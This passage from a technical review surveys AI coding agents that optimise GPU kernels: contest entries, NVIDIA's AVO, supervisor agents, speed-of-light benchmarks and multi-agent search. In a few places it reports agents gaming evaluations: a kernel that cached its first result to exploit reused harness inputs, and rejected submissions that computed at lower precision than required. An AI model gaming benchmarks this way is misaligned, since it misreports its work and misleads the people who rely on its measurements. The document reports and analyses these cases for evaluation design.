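LoongFlow may also have been a weak example of autonomous work. The developers of AKO, a harness that one contest team adapted, found that search-based methods did far worse during the contest than coding agents that optimised kernels directly (cited in *FastKernels*). Oliaro and colleagues describe the result as a comparison of the same agents with and without expert directions, but the two versions used different agent systems.

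The contest's checks also found errors in the submitted DSA indexer kernel, for two of the 128 input sizes. Shui and colleagues had normally tested each size three times with random values. For one of the two sizes, the kernel failed 3 of 200 further tests. At that rate, three tests would find the error only 4.4% of the time, and about 200 would be needed for a 95% chance of finding it.

The errors arise when two tokens have almost equal scores, because slight rounding differences can then change which token makes the top 2,048. An older version passed all 1,206 repeated tests, but the time of 6.9 microseconds in the table is for the faulty version. Under the contest's rules, an error on any input size reduces a kernel's score to zero.

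### What other contest teams did

Autonomous agents did well elsewhere in the contest. A team from the University of Washington won the autonomous GDN category and placed third in autonomous DSA and second in assisted GDN. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao et al., 2026) reports that agents wrote every line of all three entries. Autonomous and assisted entries were ranked separately, so the team's first place does not show that the autonomous GDN kernel was faster than the assisted one. An autonomous entry from MIT's HAN Lab also won the MoE category, according to *FastKernels*.

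In the Washington team's assisted work, the person usually wrote one sentence about what to try next and never opened the kernel's source. Some sentences named a technique, such as tensor cores or warp specialisation, and others pointed to a measurement, as KernelSeek's questions did.

The company Intellifusion used a similar division of labour. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that planned, wrote, profiled and merged kernels, while people redirected the search when it stalled. Luo and colleagues observed that the agents preferred small changes even after progress had stopped, sometimes reverted a good change because an unrelated bug had caused a failure, and often missed useful reference code. They found that general directions, like those a manager gives, were enough to correct these habits.

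Their MoE kernel was 1.71 times as fast as the FlashInfer baseline in the official evaluation, compared with 1.68 for the top entry in the assisted category. Shui and colleagues' figure of 1.62 is not directly comparable, because they divided the average times, whereas the contest averaged the speedups over all inputs. Luo and colleagues ran their system only with human direction, so their account supports the explanation but does not measure the effect of that direction.

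They also saw why suspiciously large gains should be questioned. Early MoE kernels appeared to be more than 1,000 times as fast as the PyTorch reference. The agent had written a kernel that stored its first result and returned it on later runs, which worked because the harness reused the same input arrays.

### Testing the directions alone

A later benchmark, *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of expert advice from most of the other differences. It gave five models 26 kernel tasks on a B200, once with written design advice and once without, with the same tools and a limit of 350 turns each time. The advice explained the algorithm, data movement and low-level techniques, but contained no expert code or specific settings such as tile sizes.

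One task comes from Muon, a method for training neural networks. The task is to apply five updates to a 4,096-by-11,008 matrix. The direct version needs two multiplications with this large matrix per update, or ten in total. The advice is to combine several updates on smaller square matrices first, which leaves four multiplications with the large one.

With the advice, the share of correct results across all five models rose from 93.1% to 98.5%. Three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol) solved every task with and without the advice, and their geometric mean speedup rose by about 47%, from 1.69 to 2.49. No person intervened during the run.

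This is the best evidence that directions help, because the budget and tools stayed the same. It also limits Oliaro and colleagues' claim that agents lack direction rather than information, since the advice supplied both. ARSENAL's manuals and general hints did not visibly help it, so the advice may have helped because Li and colleagues explained a complete design for the particular task.

The benchmark probably overstates the average benefit, because Li and colleagues chose tasks for which experts had already found a better algorithm or way of moving data. The agents also did not always carry out the advice. A language model scored their code against the expert design without seeing the running times, and the average rose only from 57 to 70 out of 100.

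## AVO: seven days of unattended work on an attention kernel

In KernelSeek and many of the contest entries, a person redirected the agent when it stalled. In NVIDIA's AVO, a program does this instead. AVO, first described by Chen and colleagues in March 2026, worked on an attention kernel for seven days without human intervention. The resulting kernel was faster than both FlashAttention-4 and NVIDIA's cuDNN with a causal mask, and level or slightly ahead without one. This run is the strongest published evidence in favour of letting a kernel agent work unattended.

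### From mutation to agents

AVO stands for "agentic variation operators", a term from evolutionary search. Such a search keeps a population of programs with their scores and repeats two steps:

```
new program = Vary(population)
population  = Update(population, new program, its score)
```

Vary, the variation operator, makes a new program from existing ones. Update adds it to the population and may drop weak members. In classical genetic programming, Vary changes a program at random or combines parts of two programs.

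FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, use a language model instead, and Pelleriti and colleagues list seven open-source frameworks that followed them. The model writes the new program, but fixed code chooses which old programs it sees:

```
Vary(population) = Generate(Sample(population))
```

*Kernel-Smith* (2026) applies this method to kernels. At each step, its framework picks some of the fastest kernels from an archive and some from other regions of the search space. It puts them in a prompt with the PyTorch reference, and the model proposes a new kernel. The archive borrows from MAP-Elites, a method that groups programs by their features and keeps good ones from each group, so an unusual design can stay in the archive even if it is slower than the fastest kernel.

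In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, the model can't consult a manual, run a profiler or repair a compilation error before the framework scores its program. Chen and colleagues replaced both sampling and generation with a coding agent:

```
Vary(population) = Agent(population, knowledge base, scoring function)
```

The knowledge base contains programming guides, the specification of NVIDIA's low-level instructions and the source code of existing kernels, including FlashAttention-4. The scoring function returns one throughput figure for each test configuration. The agent decides which old versions to read, what to change and when to test. It may build and discard many kernels before it submits one, so if a new design is slower at first, the agent can tune it before it is compared with the best version.

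AVO's main run had little in common with an evolutionary search. It kept a single line of versions rather than a population, and it followed the basic loop's greedy rule, except that it also accepted ties. But the agent did much more work on each submission than in the basic loop, and it could return to failed attempts because they stayed in its conversation history.

### Five hundred directions, forty versions

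The coding agent was a general-purpose one that NVIDIA had developed in-house and had not adapted to kernels. Its task was to optimise the forward pass of attention on a B200 for 16-bit numbers, vectors of length 128 and texts of 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, with and without a causal mask.

In seven days, AVO explored more than 500 directions and committed 40 versions. It spent an average of about 20 minutes on each direction, whereas AutoKernel's schedule allows 90 seconds per trial. AVO explored an average of at least twelve directions for every version it committed, so a rule of moving on after five failures in a row would probably have ended the run early.

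With a causal mask, the final kernel was 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4–3.5% faster than cuDNN. Without the mask, it was 1.8–2.4% faster than cuDNN on the longer texts, and its differences from both kernels on the shorter texts were within measurement noise. Its highest throughput was 1,668 TFLOPS, or 74% of the B200's nominal peak of 2,250.

AVO's lead depends on who measured the competing kernels. Against the speeds Zadouri and colleagues published, its largest lead over FlashAttention-4 falls to 8.8% and its largest lead over cuDNN rises to 7.5%.

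Chen and colleagues compared the kernels on the same eight configurations that had guided the search, so the agent could have fitted its kernel to them. A wider test on 80 combinations of batch size, text length and mask showed little sign of this. The agent's kernel was faster than FlashAttention-4 in 74 of them and faster than cuDNN in 68, with average leads of 3.0% and 10.0%. For a user of FlashAttention-4, 3.0% is a better estimate of the gain than the headline 10.5%.

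### Three edits explained

Chen and colleagues examined three changes closely by comparing the versions just before and after each one. The percentages are gains in geometric mean throughput.

| Change | Versions | Without causal mask | With causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling without a branch | 19 → 20 | +8.1% | +1.6% |
| Overlapping correction with multiplication | 29 → 30 | +1.1% | +0.4% |
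| Moving registers between groups of warps | 32 → 33 | +2.1% | about 0 |

Like FlashAttention-4, the AVO kernel uses warp specialisation. Besides the softmax warps, it has correction warps, which rescale the partial output when the running maximum rises. Each block handles two tiles of queries, alternating between them on the tensor cores.

The first edit concerns the rescaling. If the maximum has not risen, the correct factor is 1, so it seems sensible to skip the multiplication. FlashAttention-4 does this, and also skips it when the maximum has risen only slightly. The whole warp rescales if any of its threads requires it. Version 19 of the AVO kernel contained a similar check.

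But the check itself takes time. For every tile of keys, the threads of a warp have to find out whether any of them needs rescaling. The possibility that they take different paths also forces the kernel to use a strict memory fence, an instruction that makes the warp wait until all its pending writes have finished. Version 20 removed the choice:

```
version 19:  if any thread in the warp needs rescaling:
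                 output = output × factor
             wait until all writes have finished

version 20:  factor = 1 wherever rescaling is unnecessary
             output = output × factor
             keep the writes in order, without waiting
```

Multiplying by 1 is wasted work, but it takes less time than the check did. The threads now always follow the same path, so a lighter memory fence is safe. These savings apply to every tile of keys. With 128 keys per tile, as in FlashAttention-4, a text of 32,768 tokens has 256 key tiles, and the kernel goes through all of them for each tile of queries. The gain is smaller with a causal mask because partly masked tiles still use the old code.

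The second edit removes a wait. After multiplying the softmax weights by the values, the kernel has to normalise the output of each query tile. In version 29, the correction warps waited for both multiplications before they normalised either tile. In version 30, they start on tile A while the tensor cores work on tile B:

```
version 29   tensor cores:  [ tile A ][ tile B ]
             correction:                        [ A ][ B ]

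version 30   tensor cores:  [ tile A ][ tile B ]
             correction:              [ A ]     [ B ]
```

The third edit redistributes registers. A multiprocessor has 65,536 of them, which is enough for 2,048 registers in each of the 32 thread positions of a warp. The kernel divides these 2,048 among its 16 warps:

```
version 32:  8 softmax × 192 + 4 correction × 80 + 4 other × 48 = 2,048
version 33:  8 softmax × 184 + 4 correction × 88 + 4 other × 56 = 2,048
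```

Version 32 divided registers among the warps as FlashAttention-4 does. Profiling showed that the correction warps had too few and were moving values to slower memory, while the softmax warps, which process the scores in small portions, had some to spare. The second edit made this shortage more harmful because the correction warps now ran alongside the multiplication, where any delay in them could hold up the kernel. A tuning program could also have tried the new register counts, but the agent used the profile to decide where to look.

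The three gains compound to 11.6% without a causal mask but only about 2% with one. The kernel's clear lead over FlashAttention-4 is on causal attention, so most of that lead must come from other changes. The 8.1% gain is over AVO's own version 19. On short texts without a mask, the final kernel only matched its rivals, so much of that gain went into catching up.

### When small edits are the right ones

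The largest gains came in versions 8, 13, 20, 30 and 33. The versions between them refined details without measurably affecting speed. Version 8 interleaved the two matrix multiplications and introduced a faster way to apply the causal mask, and version 13 reorganised the softmax into a single pass. Chen and colleagues call all five jumps architectural, although version 33 only moves registers. The agent made its larger changes first and fine-tuned later, the reverse of the order in AutoKernel's playbook.

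The agent could read FlashAttention-4's source, so it did not have to discover the design. The run therefore shows that an agent can improve an expert's kernel, but not that it could have invented one. Human engineers also build on earlier kernels. For example, FlashAttention-4 reuses FlashAttention-3's alternating schedule.

Whether the plateaus count as drift depends on whether larger gains were available. Zadouri and colleagues' roofline suggests that a kernel at 74% of the nominal peak does not have much room left. The exponentials take as long as the matrix multiplications, and reading from shared memory takes three quarters as long. The units that do this work can run at the same time, but each is busy for most of that time. An edit can still gain speed by reducing the time that one part of the chip spends waiting for another, as all three edits above do.

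Even so, a larger gain was possible. In September, Stashuk and colleagues used a fixed shift to remove the rescaling that AVO had only sped up. Without a causal mask, their kernel was about 13% faster than FlashAttention-4 at every sequence length they tested. It reached 1,787 TFLOPS, compared with AVO's 1,668, although the two teams tested under different conditions. An earlier system, FlashDecoding++, had already used a fixed shift for text generation.

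The fixed shift has drawbacks that may have ruled it out for AVO. Stashuk and colleagues combined it with a rougher approximation of the exponential, and their output has about twice the relative error of FlashAttention-4's. Scores outside the expected range can also make the kernel fail, so a program has to check the range or switch to the ordinary method. On causal attention, their kernel is slightly slower than a later build of FlashAttention-4, whereas AVO's beat the version available to it by at least 5%. The best kernel might combine the two approaches.

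With the rescaling gone, there is very little room left for speedup. In a profile of Stashuk and colleagues' kernel, the tensor cores are busy for about 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles. Unless the amount of matrix arithmetic changes, no edit could make this kernel more than 3.7% faster at the same clock speed, so small edits are the sensible choice. The kernel reaches only 79% of the nominal peak, but this figure makes the room for improvement look larger than it is. The shortfall is presumably due to the chip lowering its clock speed under such a heavy load.

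Expert-tuned code is not always this close to the hardware limit. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), agents started with a hand-tuned Triton kernel for k-means, a method that sorts data into clusters. They rewrote it in CUDA to use the H100's own tensor-core instructions, and the new kernel ran 1.71 times as fast on the default workload. On workloads limited by memory bandwidth, it only matched the old one. An estimate of the hardware limit is therefore a better guide than the existing code's reputation to whether a large change is worth trying.

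### Other kernels and other search systems

After the seven-day run, Chen and colleagues asked the agent to adapt its kernel to grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share the same keys and values. This took about 30 minutes. In two layouts from the Qwen3 language models, the new kernel was up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 7.0% faster than cuDNN. The calculation for each query head is the same in both kinds of attention, which is probably why the optimisations carried over.

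Chen and colleagues also compared AVO with three evolutionary systems: K-Search, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The tasks were GQA decode and two kernels for multi-head latent attention (MLA), DeepSeek's method of compressing keys and values. Each system had one H100 and as much time as K-Search, the slowest of the three, needed for the task, an average of 11.22 hours.

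K-Search was also the best of the three. AVO's kernels were 33.0% faster than K-Search's on GQA decode, 38.6% faster on MLA decode and 22.0% faster on MLA prefill, with a geometric mean of 31%. FlashInfer's code was much harder to beat. AVO's kernels were faster than FlashInfer's on 60.4% of the GQA decode workloads but only 10.5% of the MLA prefill workloads.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the comparison that the gains come from the variation operator alone. This conclusion is too strong, because AVO also had its knowledge base and a supervisor. Equal time also doesn't guarantee equal use of the language model, since an agent that reads, tests and debugs may use far more tokens.

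Running AVO as a population also helped a little. Over 32 hours, eight copies that exchanged kernels every four hours produced kernels 4.0–12.6% faster than the best of eight copies working alone.

### A supervisor in place of a person

AVO's supervisor steps in when the main agent runs out of ideas or keeps cycling through edits that fail. It reviews the whole run and suggests several new directions, but according to NVIDIA (2026), the main agent still decides what to read, change and test. NVIDIA later used the same agent to complete every public level of the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

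Chen and colleagues tested the supervisor by running AVO for 24 hours with and without it, using the same model, tools and GPU. They tested the knowledge base the same way.

| System | GQA decode on an H100 (µs) | 8-bit MoE layer on a B200 (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Full AVO | 18.39 | 327.16 |
| Without the supervisor | 34.57 | 484.01 |
| Without the knowledge base | 18.84 | 373.69 |

Without the supervisor, the kernels took 1.88 and 1.48 times as long to run. Removing the manuals and reference code made them only 2% and 14% slower. This is consistent with ARSENAL, which did not visibly benefit from its reading material.

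The table has only one result per condition, so chance may have affected it. In the population experiment, the best of eight AVO runs reached 15.54 microseconds on GQA decode. The 18.39 microseconds in the table is about 18% slower, though that run was also eight hours shorter. A difference of this size could easily hide or create the knowledge base's 2% effect, but it is far too small to explain the supervisor's effect.

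The supervisor's effect on GQA decode is also larger than AVO's 33% lead over K-Search on the same task, so much of that lead may come from the supervision rather than the agent's freedom within each step.

The supervisor also did more than correct a preference for small edits. It intervened in stalls where the agent fixed one compilation error only to expose another, alternated between fast but incorrect kernels and correct but slow ones, or slowed the kernel by using more registers. An agent can also get stuck in these ways while attempting a structural change.

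Cao and colleagues built a supervisor with wider powers. It can create agents with new roles, run them in parallel and decide what they must record for later agents. The main test was MLA decode on an H100, with FlashInfer's kernel as the baseline.

On this task, a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly drifted towards small changes. WGMMA, Hopper's own tensor-core instruction, is hard to use correctly. After repeated failures, the agent switched to WMMA, an easier interface that makes less use of the tensor cores, and used its budget to tune that design. Its kernel reached 0.51 times the speed of FlashInfer, while the supervised team's kernel reached about 0.74 times on the same budget.

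When the supervised team moved away from WGMMA early on, the supervisor added an agent that blocked any version without it. The first correct WGMMA kernel ran at 0.065 times the baseline speed, less than half as fast as the previous version, which ran at 0.15 times. AutoKernel and AVO's own rule for committing versions would both have discarded this kernel, but the team continued from it.

Three later teams failed to use WGMMA for the second matrix multiplication, of the softmax weights by the values. The supervisor gave this problem to a separate agent, which also failed, while another agent tuned the main kernel and raised its speed from 0.34 to 0.49. Another new agent was assigned to read all the earlier reports. A recommendation in one of them, to keep the softmax weights in registers, had never reached the shared notes. The idea worked, and with both multiplications on WGMMA, further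 tuning made the kernel another 32% faster. With a larger budget, the final kernel was 1.21 times as fast as FlashInfer's.

To measure what the supervisor adds, Cao and colleagues also ran a team with four fixed roles, which reached 0.31. This comparison is weak because the fixed team ran only once and the paper's introduction gives its result as 0.55. A comparison with two other kernel systems, CUDAForge and the same group's earlier K-Search, is more convincing. All three systems used Claude Opus 4.6 and had $800 for each of two runs.

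| System | Speed relative to FlashInfer, two runs | Instructions for matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving Agent Teams | 0.72 and 0.69 | WGMMA |
| K-Search | 0.60 and 0.60 | WMMA |
| CUDAForge | 0.45 and 0.28 | no tensor cores |

Both supervised runs ended with the harder design, and none of the four unsupervised runs did. There were only six runs, and the systems differ in more than supervision, but this is the result one would expect if a supervisor helps agents persist with a difficult structural change.

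## SOL-ExecBench: measuring against the hardware's limit, and searching with many agents

A supervisor that pushes agents towards a harder design needs some reason to think a faster kernel is possible. For MLA decode, that reason was FlashInfer's kernel, and for KernelSeek it was FlashAttention-3. Many operations have no such kernel to compare against, but engineers can still calculate the shortest time the hardware would need. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) does this for 235 problems and builds a benchmark around the results.

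NVIDIA released the benchmark in March 2026. A language model extracted 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 models for text, images, audio and video, and the team selected the problems from these. The benchmark has 94 single operations (L1), 82 larger blocks such as whole decoder layers (L2), 33 problems that use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers (Quantization) and 26 problems from FlashInfer's own benchmark. Most problems have 16 input shapes, and every kernel runs on a B200 with its clock fixed at 1,500 MHz.

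### Calculating the speed of light

The bound for each problem is a roofline for the whole computation:

```
speed-of-light time = max( operations / peak arithmetic rate,
                           bytes moved after fusion / memory bandwidth )
```

One L1 problem is to multiply attention outputs by a weight matrix and add another array. If a kernel does both in one pass, it moves about 126 MB, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at the B200's memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.06 milliseconds, so it sets the lower bound on the kernel's runtime.

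A tool named SOLAR derives these numbers from the PyTorch source. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR*, explain why a language model should not estimate the bound directly. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate it for 270 KernelBench problems, it was right on 83% of them but on only 38% of the complete networks in Level 3, and 20 of its 46 wrong estimates were off by more than a factor of ten. SOLAR uses a language model only to translate the program into simple loops. It then runs the translation, compares the output with the original program's, and counts operations and bytes with ordinary code.

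Because the bound covers the whole computation, it includes gains that a profiler cannot show. Huang and colleagues give the example of two successive matrix multiplications on an H100:

| | Operations | Memory traffic | Shortest time | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kernels | 83.9 million | 2.03 MB | 1.00 µs | memory |
| One fused kernel | 83.9 million | 0.99 MB | 0.82 µs | arithmetic |

On KernelBench's complete networks, allowing for fusion revealed up to 7.8 times more headroom than bounding each operation separately.

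### Why a speedup of 2 can mean very different things

Suppose two kernels each take 100 microseconds, and an agent makes both twice as fast. The times are invented:

| | Bound of 5 µs | Bound of 45 µs |
|---|---|---|
| Time after the 2× speedup | 50 µs | 50 µs |
| Further speedup possible | 10× | 1.11× |
| SOL score | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The first kernel could have become 20 times as fast, which takes 4.3 doublings, and the agent has achieved only one, so it should probably look for a new design. For the second kernel, only small refinements remain. The agent cannot tell which case it is in from the speedup alone.

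The last row uses the benchmark's own score. With *T_b* for the time of an optimised baseline, *T_k* for the candidate's time and *T_SOL* for the bound,

```
score = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))
```

A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the bound scores 1. The formula simplifies to 1 / (2 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of the gap between the baseline time and the bound that the kernel has closed. A score of 0.56 means the kernel has closed about 21% of the gap.

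This identity also weakens one of the paper's arguments. Lin and colleagues validate the score by showing that its correlation with the share of the gap closed is 0.98, compared with 0.81 for speedup. But when the score and the share use the same baseline, the score is a rescaling of the share, so a high correlation is guaranteed. They also report that kernels with a speedup of 3 had closed from under 20% to over 80% of the gap. The low end of that range conflicts with their own definition, because a threefold speedup removes two thirds of the original time and so must close at least two thirds of the gap.

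The comparison of speedup with the remaining distance from the bound is more useful. The correlation between the two across all workloads was only 0.10, and some kernels that were ten times as fast as PyTorch were still more than ten times slower than the bound.

A weak baseline can distort the picture even more. The benchmark's PyTorch reference programs are written to be readable, so NVIDIA had agents produce a faster PyTorch version of each as the baseline for the score. On four problems, Kundu and colleagues give their kernels' speedups over both, as of 20 August 2026:

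| Problem | Over the PyTorch reference | Over the optimised baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output projection (L1-030) | 1.40× | 1.06× |
| Mixture-of-experts, backward pass (L2-025) | 291× | 1.13× |
| Attention with 4-bit numbers (Quant-031) | 1,327× | 43.8× |
| Attention over paged memory (FI-014) | 61,973× | 144× |

The second kernel ran 291 times as fast as the reference, but its score of 0.535 means it closed only about 13% of the gap between the optimised baseline and the bound.

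NVIDIA has not released the code for the optimised baselines and may replace them with faster ones, which would lower every existing score without changing how far each kernel is from the hardware limit.

### Where the bound can mislead

SOLAR uses the arrays' shapes but not their contents, so it cannot account for shortcuts that depend on particular values. A chip that lowers its clock speed under load may also be unable to reach the bound.

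A more serious limitation for structural changes is that the bound counts the operations in the reference program. In the Muon task described earlier, a better algorithm replaced ten large multiplications with four, and a bound based on the original ten could make such a kernel look impossibly fast. SOLAR found that reordering the multiplications in DeepSeek's attention would reduce the arithmetic by a factor of 2.04. An agent that reaches the bound should therefore conclude only that the current algorithm has little left to gain, because a different algorithm might still be faster.

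When a kernel beats the bound, Lin and colleagues check both the bound and the kernel for errors. Cheating is common enough to justify this. NVIDIA rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) while producing the baselines. The largest group of rejected kernels calculated at lower precision than the task required and converted the result back.

However, the bound alone catches few such cases. In their KernelBench study, Hari and colleagues found that most cheating kernels were too slow to beat it, and that a language model reviewing the code caught far more. Without filtering, GPT-5.2's average speedup in one set-up would have appeared to be 5.34 instead of 2.85.

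### Using the remaining gap to choose the next edit

The same study shows how an agent can use the bound during a search. Its compact language, μCUTLASS, is used to name tile shapes, schedules and fusions. The grammar is about 170 lines long, and a typical kernel takes 10 to 20 lines. A compiler generates the CUDA code from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library and rejects impossible combinations before the slow build starts.

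Switching to a different schedule might mean rewriting hundreds of lines of CUDA, but in μCUTLASS it means changing one named setting, so a structural change takes about as much effort as a micro-optimisation. The language covers only matrix multiplications, convolutions and the steps around them, and the agent has to write anything else itself.

In the more structured of the two versions that Hari and colleagues tested, the agent measures its best kernel, compares it with the bound, proposes several ideas and ranks them. It then gives each of the top two ideas four attempts before it writes a summary and starts the next round. A new design therefore gets a few chances to recover from a slow or broken first version. The ranking formula is

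```
g     = best time so far / speed-of-light time
value = (expected speedup)^(1 + max(0, log10(g/5))) / (implementation risk × performance risk)
```

Suppose the agent expects a speedup of 1.2 from a new block size, with both risks at 1, and a speedup of 3 from a new design, with both risks at 2. When the kernel is five times slower than the bound, the exponent is 1, so the block size scores 1.2 and the new design 0.75. When the kernel is 50 times slower, the exponent is 2, so the block size scores 1.44 and the new design 2.25. The formula favours ambitious ideas only when the kernel is far from the bound, and it depends on the agent's own estimates of speedup and risk.

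The table gives geometric mean speedups over PyTorch on 59 KernelBench problems, with 40 attempts per problem:

| Model | Plain agent | With guidance | With μCUTLASS | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | about 1.7 | 1.69 | 2.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.04 | about 2.2 | 2.85 | 2.79 |

For the weakest and strongest models, the language helped much more than the guidance did. GPT-5.2 gained nothing from guidance once it had μCUTLASS.

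Hari and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time. For GPT-5-mini without μCUTLASS, every part mattered, especially ranking the ideas and writing summaries. With μCUTLASS, only the comparison with the bound clearly mattered, and removing it lowered the speedup from 1.56 to 1.20. For GPT-5.2 without μCUTLASS, removing any one part made no real difference.

A repeat of the full GPT-5-mini set-up, with extra instructions against cheating, reached 1.22 instead of 1.56, and one version with a part missing reached 1.74. So the rise from 1.27 to 1.56 is no larger than the differences between similar runs, but the effect of the language is far larger. GPT-5.2 is also well behind current models, which may need this kind of steering even less.

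### When to stop

A bound can also tell an agent when to stop. Hari and colleagues replayed their logs to see what would have happened if each search had ended early. They considered stopping only once a kernel was faster than PyTorch. For GPT-5.2 with μCUTLASS and guidance, the results were:

| Stop when the kernel is within | Or after this many attempts without progress | Tokens saved | Mean speedup kept |
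|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the bound | – | 15% | 99.6% |
| 2 times the bound | – | 20% | 97% |
| 4 times the bound | – | 42% | 90% |
| 2 times the bound | 16 | 36% | 94% |
| 2 times the bound | 4 | 61% | 85% |

The last row is relevant to AutoKernel, which moves on after five reverts in a row. Stopping after four attempts without progress saved the most tokens but lost 15% of the mean speedup, because some gains came after longer stalls. Stopping very close to the bound lost almost no speedup.

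Across nine combinations of model and set-up, the best rules saved 19–43% of the tokens and kept at least 95% of the speedup. Hari and colleagues chose each rule from 48 candidates using the same logs they measured the savings on, so the savings on new problems would probably be smaller.

### A planner and many workers

If one agent tends to stay near its current design, running many agents might cover more designs. In April 2026, NVIDIA and the coding company Cursor described such a run on all 235 problems in *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues). A planner agent divided the problems among worker agents and shifted effort between them according to the measured results. A single text file set out the rules, tests and output format. The agents worked for three weeks on 27 B200 GPUs without help from developers.

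The system wrote its kernels in two separate runs, one in CUDA C with PTX (NVIDIA's low-level instructions) and the other in CuTe DSL, a higher-level language. CuTe DSL is rare in public code, so the agents had to learn it from documentation.

The 235 kernels were on average 1.38 times as fast as the optimised baselines. Of these, 45 were more than twice as fast, but 86 did not beat the baseline. The median score was 0.56, which means a typical kernel closed about a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the hardware limit.

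The best results came from changes specific to the problem. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the agent found that rounding numbers to 4 bits was the main bottleneck. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the agent replaced the usual scaling and rounding with a comparison against precomputed thresholds, which contributed to a 39% speedup. An attention kernel reached a score of 0.97. By contrast, a general matrix multiplication reached 86% of cuBLAS's speed, although it was up to 9% faster than cuBLAS on small inputs.

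The two companies attribute the remaining gap to having hundreds of problems and agents but only 27 GPUs. They did not test this with more GPUs. They also did not run a single agent with the same budget, so the result does not show how much the planner and its workers added.

### Agents that share what they learn

Kundu and colleagues made a more direct comparison with KernelArc, whose single-agent matrix multiplication appeared earlier. In the multi-agent version, each agent starts with its own subset of eight strategies, which include fusion, number precision and scheduling. The agents share short notes on what worked, what failed and why, and can read one another's best kernels.

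They tested it on FI-014, the problem of attention over paged memory. Every run had about 100 attempts in total, so two agents had 50 each. The table gives geometric means over five runs per set-up.

| Set-up | Speedup over the run's own seed | Final time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 142.6× | 13.2 µs |
| Two agents, shared notes limited to 16 of each type | 182.7× | 9.2 µs |
| Two agents, unlimited shared notes | 290.8× | 8.5 µs |

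The final kernels differ in running time by a factor of 1.55. Kundu and colleagues emphasise that the last speedup is 2.04 times the first, but the runs started from seeds of different speeds. Judged by final time, two sharing agents did clearly better than one, while the limit on notes made little difference.

The test cannot separate the effects of the second agent, the notes and access to the other agent's kernels. The statistical evidence is also weak. The probability of a speedup difference this large arising by chance was 4.7%, and rose to 9.1% when one single-agent run that had not followed the protocol was excluded. In pilot runs, four agents did not consistently outperform two.

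On L1-030, a single agent stalled at a score of 0.441, below the baseline, and the multi-agent system reached 0.546. The winning kernel used NVIDIA's library to add the second array as part of the multiplication, with a table of library settings for different input sizes. It contained no new matrix multiplication. On 20 August 2026, KernelArc's kernels ranked first on all five problems it had entered.

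### An archive of slower kernels

Amazon's *CompoundingKernel* (November 2026) uses parallel search on a much larger scale, with more than a thousand agent sessions running at once. The agents all use Claude Opus 5.5. They start each problem from its PyTorch definition and see no reference kernels.

An archive stores every correct kernel with its measurements and the kernel it came from. A controller agent searches the archive and either picks a kernel to develop, called the parent, or asks for a completely new design. It then writes a different direction for each available child agent. Each child edits the code, repairs it until it compiles and passes a first test, and submits it for full measurement. The child normally stops at its first correct kernel, and the controller decides what to do next.

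The controller can pick a parent that is slower than the current best, which a greedy loop would have discarded. The history of one kernel, a decoder layer with 4-bit numbers, shows why this matters. The speedups are over the benchmark's baseline on Amazon's own GPUs:

| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Before the change | 9.71× |
| Attention rewritten for Blackwell's tensor-core instructions | 1.52× |
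| Register shortage repaired | 7.10× |
| New attention combined with the best kernel at the time | 13.97× |
| Best version, 260 steps later | 27.36× |

The rewrite made the kernel more than six times slower, and the first repair did not restore its old speed. The best kernel descended from the rewrite was eventually about 10% faster than the best kernel without it, which reached 24.87×. That comparison is uneven, though, because 93% of the run's kernels descended from the rewrite and the other lines received few attempts.

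Of the 235 final kernels, 75 had such a detour in their ancestry, meaning an ancestor that was more than 10% slower than the best kernel available when the controller picked it. In some of these cases, the ancestor was slower overall but faster for certain input sizes, and a child kernel combined its design with that of the best kernel.

*AgentDiscover* (2026) offers evidence that an archive is useful in a wider range of tasks. Its coding agent also uses a database of past attempts to direct the search, and it outperformed earlier search frameworks in kernel engineering, biology, algorithm design and mathematics.

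By 11 November 2026, Amazon's kernels were 4.40 times as fast as the optimised baselines on the 209 problems of the three public boards it had entered. They ranked first on all three that day, with mean scores of 0.823 for L1, 0.819 for L2 and 0.910 for Quantization. Other teams had briefly overtaken them in the preceding days.

The kernels were slower than the baseline on two problems. One was L1-030, where the kernel ran at 0.96 times the baseline's speed and KernelArc's had reached 1.06 times. Plain matrix multiplications and full layers were furthest from the bound.

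Cursor's 1.38 and Amazon's 4.40 are both speedups over optimised baselines. Comparing them does not show how much an archive helps, because Amazon's run came seven months later and used a recent model, and the two averages cover different sets of problems.

### More attempts or better choices

*CompoundingKernel* includes a test of its controller against a fixed search program. The program scored each kernel in the archive as follows:

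```
priority = speed / best speed + 0.7 × √( ln(kernels in archive + 1) / (children so far + 1) )
```

The first term favours fast kernels, and the second favours those the search has rarely developed. Both systems used the same type of child agent and had 24 hours per problem. The controller found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems, by an average of 14%.

But the controller had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When the Amazon team counted only as many of the controller's attempts as the program had made, the controller won on 15 problems and lost on 23, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing parents intelligently and giving each child a separate direction therefore brought no visible advantage per attempt. The program was slower because it reduced the number of children per round and waited for all of them to finish before starting more. A version that kept every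 slot busy might have matched the controller.

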